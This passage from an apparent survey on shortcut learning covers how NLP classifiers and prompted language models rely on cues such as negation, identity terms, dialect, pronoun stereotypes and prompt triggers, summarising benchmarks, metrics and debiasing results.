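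| Google is a harmful monopoly | All other search engines redirect to Google |

A model that uses only the warrants makes the same choice both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. BERT averaged 50.4% accuracy when trained on the original data and tested on the balanced set, and its best run reached 53.3%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result supports this for BERT trained on these 1,210 arguments, but any model might fail to connect claim and warrant after training on so few examples. Balancing single words also does not balance combinations of words. When Niven and Kao added negated claims to the training data, BERT scored above chance, which they attribute to cues that claims and warrants share.

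### Fact verification without the evidence

The fact-verification dataset FEVER labels claims as supported, refuted, or lacking sufficient evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, and came within about eight points of a leading system that also read the evidence.

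Negation was a large part of the reason. FEVER's annotators had made many false claims by altering true ones, and 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. The share was 88% for both "failed to" and "unable to". Schuster and colleagues found these phrases with local mutual information, which multiplies the strength of a link by how often the phrase $w$ and label $l$ occur together:

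$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Unlike pointwise mutual information, this favours common phrases.

"Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models" introduces a symmetric test set, often called FEVER-Symmetric, in which cues such as negation in the claim don't predict the label. Each original pair of claim and evidence is matched with a second pair that has the same label but states a contrary fact. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, so every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it.

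| Claim | Evidence that Roth is English | Evidence that Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | supports | refutes |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | refutes | supports |

Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, so no phrase in either predicts the label. The set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, made from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

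All three models that Schuster and colleagues tested did far worse on the generated pairs than on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and the leading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar fall for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%. The scores on FEVER's own claims were therefore poor evidence that the models checked claims against the evidence provided. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa distinguished supported from refuted claims with 92.2% accuracy when it saw the evidence and 79.1% when it saw only the claims.

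Giveaway phrases may not be the only cause of the fall. The generated evidence often states something false, such as that Tim Roth is American, and BERT could have answered from what it learned in pretraining, which included Wikipedia. To check the role of knowledge, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, so even a model with no prior knowledge can predict many labels from the claims alone. This test doesn't rule out the possibility that BERT's knowledge hurt it on the invented facts. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later dataset, VitaminC, that draws on changes in Wikipedia over time and pairs similar pieces of evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it.

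### When the negation matters

A model that ignores the word "not" could pass every test in which "not" doesn't change the label, and it would lose little accuracy on the original NLI datasets. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found negation in 1.2% of SNLI's sentences, 7.2% of RTE's and 22.6% of MNLI's, compared with 9% to 30% in collections of reviews, conversations, books and Wikipedia articles. They also read 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and found that deleting the negation would not have changed the label in 48% of the SNLI pairs, 52% of the MNLI pairs and 76% of the RTE pairs.

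They criticise tautologies and triggers because both only require a model to ignore negation. Their test adds "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and people then label each new pair. For example, "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" entails "The lot had been vacant". Negating either sentence alone gives a contradiction, and negating both gives an entailment. A model that ignored negation would fail on the two contradictions. A model that predicted contradiction whenever the hypothesis contained "not" would fail when both sentences are negated.

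Hossain and colleagues made 4,500 such pairs from 1,500 originals and tested models fine-tuned on the original datasets. RoBERTa did best overall:

| Source of the pairs | All original pairs | Original pairs with negation | New pairs | Always the commonest label, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 78.1% | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | 91.6% | 91.7% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| MNLI | 87.9% | 88.0% | 66.7% | 39.3% |

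The scores on original pairs with negation didn't predict the drop in accuracy, because those negations rarely matter. Part of the drop may come from the change in label balance, since 57% of the new SNLI pairs are neutral while the training data are evenly split. Telling whether RoBERTa ignored "not" or took it as a sign of contradiction would require counting which wrong labels it gave, as well as measuring accuracy.

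A model that neither ignores "not" nor predicts contradiction whenever it appears must still work out how much of the sentence the word covers. For example, "Not the first time that they pulled that off", from *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), implies that they did pull it off. In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) built a test suite of such partial negations and found it harder for pretrained models than existing negation tests. Negation can also reverse an inference. Owning a dog entails owning an animal, but not owning an animal entails not owning a dog. According to *ScoNe* (2023), BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI failed on a dataset of such reversals but succeeded after further training on similar examples.

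### Deleting the cue in 2026

Deletion offers another way to test newer models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, prompted eight large language models with NLI pairs from which they had removed whole classes of words. They had 316 new pairs, based on text written after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have memorised them. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions that ruled out known cues, such as negation in contradictions. To compare models they measured how much of its above-chance score a model keeps:

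$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score after deletion, $s_{\text{clean}}$ the score on the full text and $c$ the chance level.

| Words left in the pairs | $R$, MNLI-style pairs | $R$, pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were deleted, which leaves "not" and "never" in place, all eight models did better on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which deletes the negations, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested on this version. The reversal is good evidence that the models can use such cues, but it does not isolate negation. Keeping only nouns and verbs also removes every other function word, and removing a "not" that matters destroys information a careful reader needs. The MNLI-style hypotheses were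 also shorter, and most pairs had only one human label.

Given the full text, every model scored at least 93% on the pairs without the cues, so these models can draw the inference when no cue is available. The results on MNLI itself were mixed. The three open models that kept most of their MNLI score without nouns lost less on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on other examples, but they lost more on the solvable examples when only nouns and verbs remained. Most of the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accessed through a provider's service did not show this pattern.

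## Testing toxicity and coreference models for identity terms and stereotypes

A toxicity classifier can learn to associate "gay" or "Muslim" with abuse, much as an inference model learns to associate "not" with contradiction. These words appear more often in abusive comments than in ordinary ones, so they predict the label. A classifier that relies on them makes mistakes mainly on harmless comments that mention the groups most often attacked.

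### Identity terms in the training comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion.

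Dixon and colleagues then counted how often 51 identity terms occur in toxic comments and in all comments. Bayes' rule converts these frequencies into the share of a word's comments that are toxic:

$$p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{toxic})\; p(\text{toxic})}{p(\text{word})}$$

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set are toxic. If the training set has the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" are toxic ($0.03 \times 0.096 / 0.005$).

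| Term | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded. For "gay", it agrees with a direct count in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), which gives 57.4% of 868 comments.

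A rule that flags every comment containing "gay" is right more often than not on these data, although over 40% of those comments are harmless. Even if every label is correct, the training set has too few harmless comments containing the word for the model to learn a better rule. Toxic comments also tend to be short, and the imbalance is worst among short comments.

### Template sentences and extra harmless examples

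To test the classifier, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into templates, half of them toxic and half not. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic whatever the term. This produced 77,000 sentences in which no identity term predicts the label. They measured bias by adding up how far the false positive rate for each term $t$, the share of its harmless sentences that the classifier flags, lies from the overall rate:

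$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

A second sum does the same for false negatives, the toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contain the affected terms, with enough at each length to bring the proportion of toxic examples for each term in line with the rest of the data. They assumed that published articles are non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. For a control model, they added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

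| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With passages containing the terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

Each of the fifty or so terms can add at most one per run, so the totals presumably add up all ten runs. If so, the typical gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11. The control shows that the extra text alone did not cause the improvement. Most of the gap remained, however, and the method requires someone to list the affected terms first. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* proposes weighting the existing examples differently instead of adding text, and reports comparable results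 on three datasets.

Another test swaps one identity term for another in the same sentence. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg et al., 2019) gives the example of classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. The test is fair only when the sentence's correct label does not depend on which group it mentions.

### Measuring each group separately

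This kind of failure barely changes overall accuracy, because comments about any one group are a small part of the data. Suppose a site has 10,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic and 200 mention a particular group.

| | Comments about the group | All other comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 48 of 50 | 675 of 750 | 723 of 800 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 90 of 150 | 181 of 9,050 | 271 of 9,200 |
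| False positive rate | 60% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 97.4% | 96.5% |

The classifier flags 60% of the harmless comments about the group but is still 96.5% accurate overall. Cutting that rate to 2%, its rate for other harmless comments, would raise overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer comparing the two classifiers by accuracy would see almost no difference.

These rates also depend on the score above which the site flags a comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a cut-off by using AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The paper computes three versions of this AUC for each group.

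| Measure | Toxic comments come from | Harmless comments come from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC | the rest of the data | the group | likely false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | the group | the rest of the data | likely false negatives for the group |

A model can have a perfect subgroup AUC and a poor BPSN AUC. Suppose it scores three harmless comments about a group at 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75, and three toxic comments about the group at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The subgroup AUC is 1 because every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one. If three toxic comments from the rest of the data score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, they score higher than the group's harmless comments in only six of the nine possible pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. Any threshold low enough to flag all three of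 those toxic comments also flags at least two of the harmless comments about the group.

Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. On template sentences with "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43, which is worse than random. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay", up from 0.57.

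A fourth measure detects upward shifts that are too small to change the order of toxic and harmless comments. Let $s$ be the score of a random harmless comment from the rest of the data and $s_g$ the score of a random harmless comment about the group:

$$\text{negative average equality gap} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(s > s_g)$$

The metric is 0 when the group's harmless comments tend to score neither higher nor lower than other harmless comments, and 0.5 when they always score higher. For "gay", it fell from 0.48 to 0.47 in the later version, which still scored harmless sentences containing the word above about 97% of other harmless sentences. This matters if a site uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first.

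Dixon and colleagues had used a single measure, pinned AUC, which compares a group's comments with a sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that it is ineffective when the share of toxic comments differs between groups, and in real comments that share differs a lot. Borkan and colleagues had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. Raters called 8.0% of all comments toxic, but 28.4% of those that mentioned homosexual people. The collection, CivilComments, later became a standard test for methods that find neglected groups automatically.

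The real comments exposed more bias than the templates did. The later version of Perspective did better than the first on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples, but the two versions differed much less when comments of all lengths were included. Results for comments that mention Black or Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no examples for those terms. The added examples seem to have helped only with the terms they covered, without teaching the model that naming a group is generally harmless.

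### Dialect and the people who label tweets

Group-wise measures are reliable only if the labels are right, and with dialect some of the error is in the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, in two widely used sets of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data about where the users were. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in one set (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

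A classifier trained on the first set was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), but it labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. Over three quarters of the tweets in that set are labelled offensive, and the share is evidently higher still for AAE, so a classifier can be right about most AAE tweets by labelling nearly all of them offensive. Accuracy can therefore mislead even when researchers compute it separately for each group. The 46.3% may also be too low, because if raters wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, its prediction counts as correct.

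Sap and colleagues tested how raters contribute to this in an experiment on 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its estimated dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average answer to whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone was 0.55 without the extra information and 0.44 with either kind. The extra information changed the labels, but this doesn't show which labels are correct because, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white.

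Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem extended beyond these two datasets. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets and ran each classifier on tweets by people whose language was mostly black-aligned or mostly white-aligned.

| Training set | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
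|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and others, 2017 | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta and others, 2018 | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta and others, 2018 | hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem, 2016 | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Part of the gap might come from a few words that are common in AAE and that the training labels link to abuse. Davidson and colleagues examined two such words, which together appear in at most 4% of the black-aligned tweets. The 2017 classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, so these two words can explain less than a third of the nearly 14-point gap. Other swear words may account for much of the rest. Davidson and colleagues expect that harmless features of the dialect also contribute, but they did not inspect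 what the classifiers had learned.

When they compared only tweets containing one of the two words, most of the gaps narrowed and some reversed. The largest remaining ratio was for tweets with a common sexist insult, where the classifier trained on the 2018 set called 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones hateful. But it called nearly all the others abusive, so almost every tweet with the word received a negative label, whoever wrote it.

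None of the tweets in this comparison had toxicity labels, so some of the difference could reflect a real difference in toxicity. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless regard the consistency across datasets as evidence of bias, and trace it to two steps in building the data. Researchers find candidate tweets by searching for keywords, which over-samples communities that use those words casually. Annotators then bring their own biases, which reflect prejudices in society and so skew the training data systematically. Expertise did not remove the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the 2016 dataset, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

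### Debiasing methods from inference applied to toxicity

Several methods developed for inference datasets reduce a model's reliance on artifacts. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, applied two kinds of these methods to RoBERTa, using about 86,000 tweets from the 2018 set. The first kind, related to the product-of-experts method, trains the main model alongside a biased model whose only input is either trigger words or the estimated dialect. The second filters the training data, keeping a third of it. The most successful filter kept the examples whose correct label was hardest for a model to predict during training.

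The table shows how often each version flagged harmless tweets, and how much more often it flagged tweets by African American authors than by white ones.

| Training | Harmless tweets naming a minority | Harmless tweets with swear words | Harmless AAE tweets | Gap between authors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| With a biased model | 11.2% | 44.6% | 16.1% | 5.1 |
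| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third of the data | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels for AAE tweets | not reported | not reported | 12.7% | 3.7 |

In the second row, the biased model used trigger words for the first two columns and dialect for the last two. Training against trigger words cut false alarms on swearing by 20 points, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. Swear words are evidence of toxicity, so a model that discounts them loses useful information. Filtering cut false alarms for identity terms by more than a third without reducing accuracy, but left the gap between authors almost unchanged.

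Zhou and colleagues also report a large improvement on possibly offensive identity terms, such as reclaimed slurs, where the false alarm rate fell from 85.7% to 71.4%. All the rates in that category are consistent with a test set of only 14 harmless tweets, in which case false alarms fell from 12 to 10.

Zhou and colleagues showed that changing about 1% of all the labels can reduce dialect bias more than elaborate training methods that leave the labels alone. They had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of these tweets' 8,260 labels, and three of the researchers agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the method in practice because the classifiers had learned from the flawed labels and GPT-3 may handle AAE poorly.

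In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) use adversarial training to penalise a model for encoding dialect. They report that this substantially reduced false positives on African American English text with little loss in classification performance. Zhou and colleagues describe the same result as a small improvement in fairness.

All these classifiers date from 2017 to 2021 and learned from fixed sets of labels. A large language model prompted to moderate comments works differently, so the percentages cannot be carried over to it. But scoring such a model against the same labels still counts agreement with a biased rater as a success.

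### Pronouns and occupations

Coreference systems can use occupational stereotypes in a similar way when they match a pronoun to a person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a challenge set called WinoBias from 40 occupations, using US labour statistics to decide which are stereotypically male or female. Women make up 2% of carpenters and 90% of nurses, for example. Its 3,160 sentences follow two patterns, illustrated here with invented sentences:

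| Type | Sentence | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lawyer hired the assistant because she needed help with a case. | knowing who hires whom, and why |
| 2 | The lawyer called the assistant and thanked him for the notes. | grammar, since a lawyer thanking himself would need "himself" |

Each sentence appears with "he" and with "she", and the right answer is the same in both. The pronoun matches the stereotype for the person it refers to in only one version. Zhao and colleagues tested a system of hand-written rules, a system with hand-chosen features and a neural network, and scored them with F1.

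| System | Type 1, stereotyped | Type 1, reversed | Type 2, stereotyped | Type 2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Features | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The gap averages 21.1 points. Two of the systems were trained on OntoNotes, which accounts for part of their gap. Over 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns in that corpus are male, and the male mentions are more than twice as likely to include a job title. The rule-based system has the largest gap of the three, but it is not trained, so training data cannot explain its gap. Such systems use lists of how often each noun occurs as male or female in large text collections.

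To remove the correlation from the training data, Zhao and colleagues replaced names with neutral codes, swapped every male expression for a female one and vice versa, and trained on the original and swapped texts together. They also replaced the neural system's word vectors with versions that others had debiased.

| Neural system | OntoNotes | Type 1, stereotyped | Type 1, reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
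| Original | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Neutral names only | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Neutral names and gender swapping | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| Neutral names, swapping and new word vectors | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

Gender swapping nearly closed the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences, but the average over the two Type 1 conditions barely changed, from 62.7 to 63.4. The system lost about as much on stereotyped sentences as it gained on reversed ones, and it did not get better at using the rest of the sentence.

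The heuristic also mattered less in ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development set, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Such text usually has other clues that identify the person, and WinoBias removes most of them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) notes that later studies still found most systems weak on the reversed sentences.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently built a similar test, Winogender, in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions one occupation and one other participant, such as a customer, and comes in versions that differ only in the pronoun's gender. A system that ignored stereotypes would link the pronoun to the same person in every version. All three systems tested strongly preferred one gender for many occupations, and these preferences correlated with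 real employment figures and with how often texts mention men and women in those jobs. Rudinger and colleagues caution that a system could pass the test and still be biased.

Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, found that Winogender contained typing errors, broke its template rules in some sentences, and treated different grammatical forms of a pronoun as equivalent. In their corrected set, every model they tested had more trouble with object forms such as "him" than with other forms. Comparing pronouns in different forms could therefore make a grammatical difficulty look like a gender preference.

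### When the stereotype is statistically accurate

Models learn these features, and researchers test for them, much as they do with negation and word overlap, but the source of the correlation is less similar. Crowd workers' habits linked "not" to contradiction, whereas most nurses are women, so the link between nurses and "she" would appear even in a perfectly representative sample of English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define artifacts by comparing a dataset with the ideal distribution for its task, so under their definition this link might not be an artifact. Eisenstein's criterion more clearly classifies it as spurious, because changing the pronoun in a WinoBias sentence never changes whom it refers to.

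Occupational gender statistics can arguably help resolve a pronoun when the sentence leaves its referent open. In "The nurse told the carpenter that she was late", if the speaker is equally likely to mean either person, and women make up 90% of nurses and 2% of carpenters, "she" refers to the nurse with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.02)$, or about 98%. But the errors, about 2% of cases, all involve female carpenters. When the sentence does identify the carpenter, a system that still follows the statistics replaces a correct answer with a guess based on carpenters in general. WinoBias tests only sentences that identify the referent, so failing it is a fault even if guessing is acceptable in ambiguous sentences.

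Removing the feature altogether is not a general solution. The models in *WikiCREM* (2019) are not given the pronoun they resolve, so by design they show no bias on Winogender. They also cannot use its gender in "Anna told Tom that she was late", where it shows that "she" is Anna. Like negation, pronoun gender is something a model needs in some sentences and should ignore in others. An identity term is usually more like the director's name in a film review, which should not affect the predicted sentiment. "I hate all Buddhists" would be just as abusive about any other group.

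## Testing large language models that are prompted and not fine-tuned

Researchers can look for the source of a classifier's heuristics in the dataset it was fine-tuned on, such as MNLI. A large language model usually gets its task in a prompt, which may include a few solved examples, and answers without any change to its weights. There may then be no task training set in which to count words, but misleading clues can still come from the model's pretraining text, the solved examples or the wording of the prompt.

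### Clues in the solved examples

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from solved examples in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether it also picks up accidental clues. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The prompt showed four labelled reviews and asked for the sentiment of another. In the altered version, every example with a particular label ended in a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews with a different label. A model that links the trigger to the first label will misclassify these reviews.

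On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of the largest OPT model fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the word and to 62.3% with the sentence. On another set, the larger GPT-2 fell from 63.5% to 22.0% with the word, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Two controls support the conclusion that the models learned the link from the prompt. Putting the trigger only in the examples changed accuracy by at most about six points, and putting it only in the test reviews changed it by less than four. One triggered example out of eight caused a large drop in accuracy, and choosing the best-performing examples did not help.

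Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely on triggers more, but their results are uneven. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered the largest OPT model's score by 34.6 points and the three smaller models' scores by 49 to 59. In a task where the trigger surrounded a film director's name, the word trigger lowered the larger GPT-2's score by 44.4 points and the largest OPT model's by only 6.6.

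It is debatable how much of a mistake it is to follow the trigger. A trigger that accompanies every positive example perfectly predicts the labels of those four examples, and a reader with no other information might rely on it. But the labels "positive" and "negative" make the intended rule clear, and a trigger such as "This is a shortcut" is unrelated to that rule.

### Remembered facts and word frequencies

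A model can also answer an inference question from memory. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this with LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used pairs of short statements about the same two things, so the label depends only on the relation between those things. Their prompts included four examples with explanations, because without them the models did little better than guessing.

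They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, with no premise, and called it attested if the model said yes. They then gave it a premise with a randomly chosen relation. "George Bush resided in Texas", for example, does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". If a model judges only the relation between the statements, this ratio should be close to 1:

$$\frac{p(\text{answers entailment} \mid \text{hypothesis attested})}{p(\text{answers entailment} \mid \text{hypothesis not attested})}$$

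When premises were paired with hypotheses at random, models were more likely to predict entailment if the hypothesis was attested, meaning that the model had judged it true on its own. They were 1.9 times as likely for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues checked the random pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments, but these would explain the ratio only if most of them had attested hypotheses. Replacing the names with placeholders or with random names of the same type also changed the models' answers, even though the correct labels stayed the same. They conclude that models use names to look up remembered statements.

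The second heuristic uses word frequency. Specific words are usually rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess entailment whenever the premise's verb phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's. Without any grasp of what the phrases mean, it would correctly guess that "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol" and that the reverse does not hold. McKenna and colleagues measured frequency with phrase counts from Google's book collection in place of the models' training data. The three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer entailment when the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one.

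Neither the attestation heuristic nor the frequency heuristic depends on artifacts in a labelled dataset. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the attestation effect resembles the success of hypothesis-only models, but comes from pretraining rather than supervised learning on flawed data. The LLaMA and PaLM models tested had only been pretrained, which supports this explanation. The frequency heuristic reflects a real regularity of English, so it would work fairly well on naturally occurring text.

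### Requests that describe the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied how much the wording of a prompt matters. They wrote more than 30 templates for RTE, with "yes" for entailment and "no" otherwise. Some described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…"), some described another task ("is this a sports news?"), and some inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. Others only joined the premise and the hypothesis.

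Given 16 solved examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did about equally well with all of these templates except those that added no text, where it scored below 50%. This is weak evidence that it misunderstood the requests, because the examples already showed the task and a sensible reader might ignore a sentence that contradicts them. The weights of ALBERT, T5 and T0 were updated on the examples, so their results with examples describe small-scale fine-tuning.

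The results without examples in the prompt are more informative. T0 was trained to follow written instructions on more than 60 datasets, none of them for inference. The 3-billion-parameter version was as accurate with misleading templates as with proper ones. Given two sentences and a question about sports news, it apparently still judged entailment. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a model is following its prompt. T0++, trained on more datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed reliably across all the template categories, but it still did well with some absurd templates.

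### Sorting shortcuts into types

Two test suites from 2024 cover a wider range of clues. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) group clues into occurrence, style and concept. They planted each type in a training set and reversed the correlation in a second test set. For example, they put "honestly" in none of the one-star Yelp reviews, all of the five-star ones, and a rising share of those in between. In the reversed test set, the one-star reviews had the word. The table gives the resulting loss in F1, on beer reviews in the last two rows and on Yelp reviews in the others.

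| Class | Planted clue | BERT | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the word "honestly" | 31.0 | 9.9 |
| Occurrence | any of 15 phrases that mean "honestly" | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| Occurrence | a country name or a city name | 33.4 | 1.9 |
| Style | formal or casual wording | 21.5 | 25.1 |
| Style | imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| Concept | whether the review also discusses aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.9 |
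| Concept | praise for aroma, when the task is to rate mouthfeel | 21.1 | 22.6 |

Llama 3 was much less sensitive than BERT to most of the clues, but no better on formality or on praise for the wrong quality. Both models were fine-tuned, so these results are weak evidence about prompting. The classification of clues is still useful for testing prompted models, because it shows that a test limited to single words would miss the clues that affected Llama 3 most.

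Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted eight models on a suite with six parts. Three parts come from HANS, the challenge set for overlap heuristics. The other three alter MNLI pairs by adding a tautology with a negation, adding a repeated tautology at different positions, or rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible. They tested the models with and without solved examples, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows selected results, with accuracy on the HANS pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

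| Model | Prompt | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | request only | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | step by step | 81.3% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | request only | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | request only | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | three examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | three examples | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

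ChatGLM3's scores of zero on the non-entailment pairs in HANS do not show that it used word overlap. Its MNLI accuracy is near the one third expected from guessing, and it answered entailment for every HANS pair, so it may just have been biased toward that answer. Llama 2's results are better evidence of the heuristic, because its MNLI accuracy was well above chance with the same three examples.

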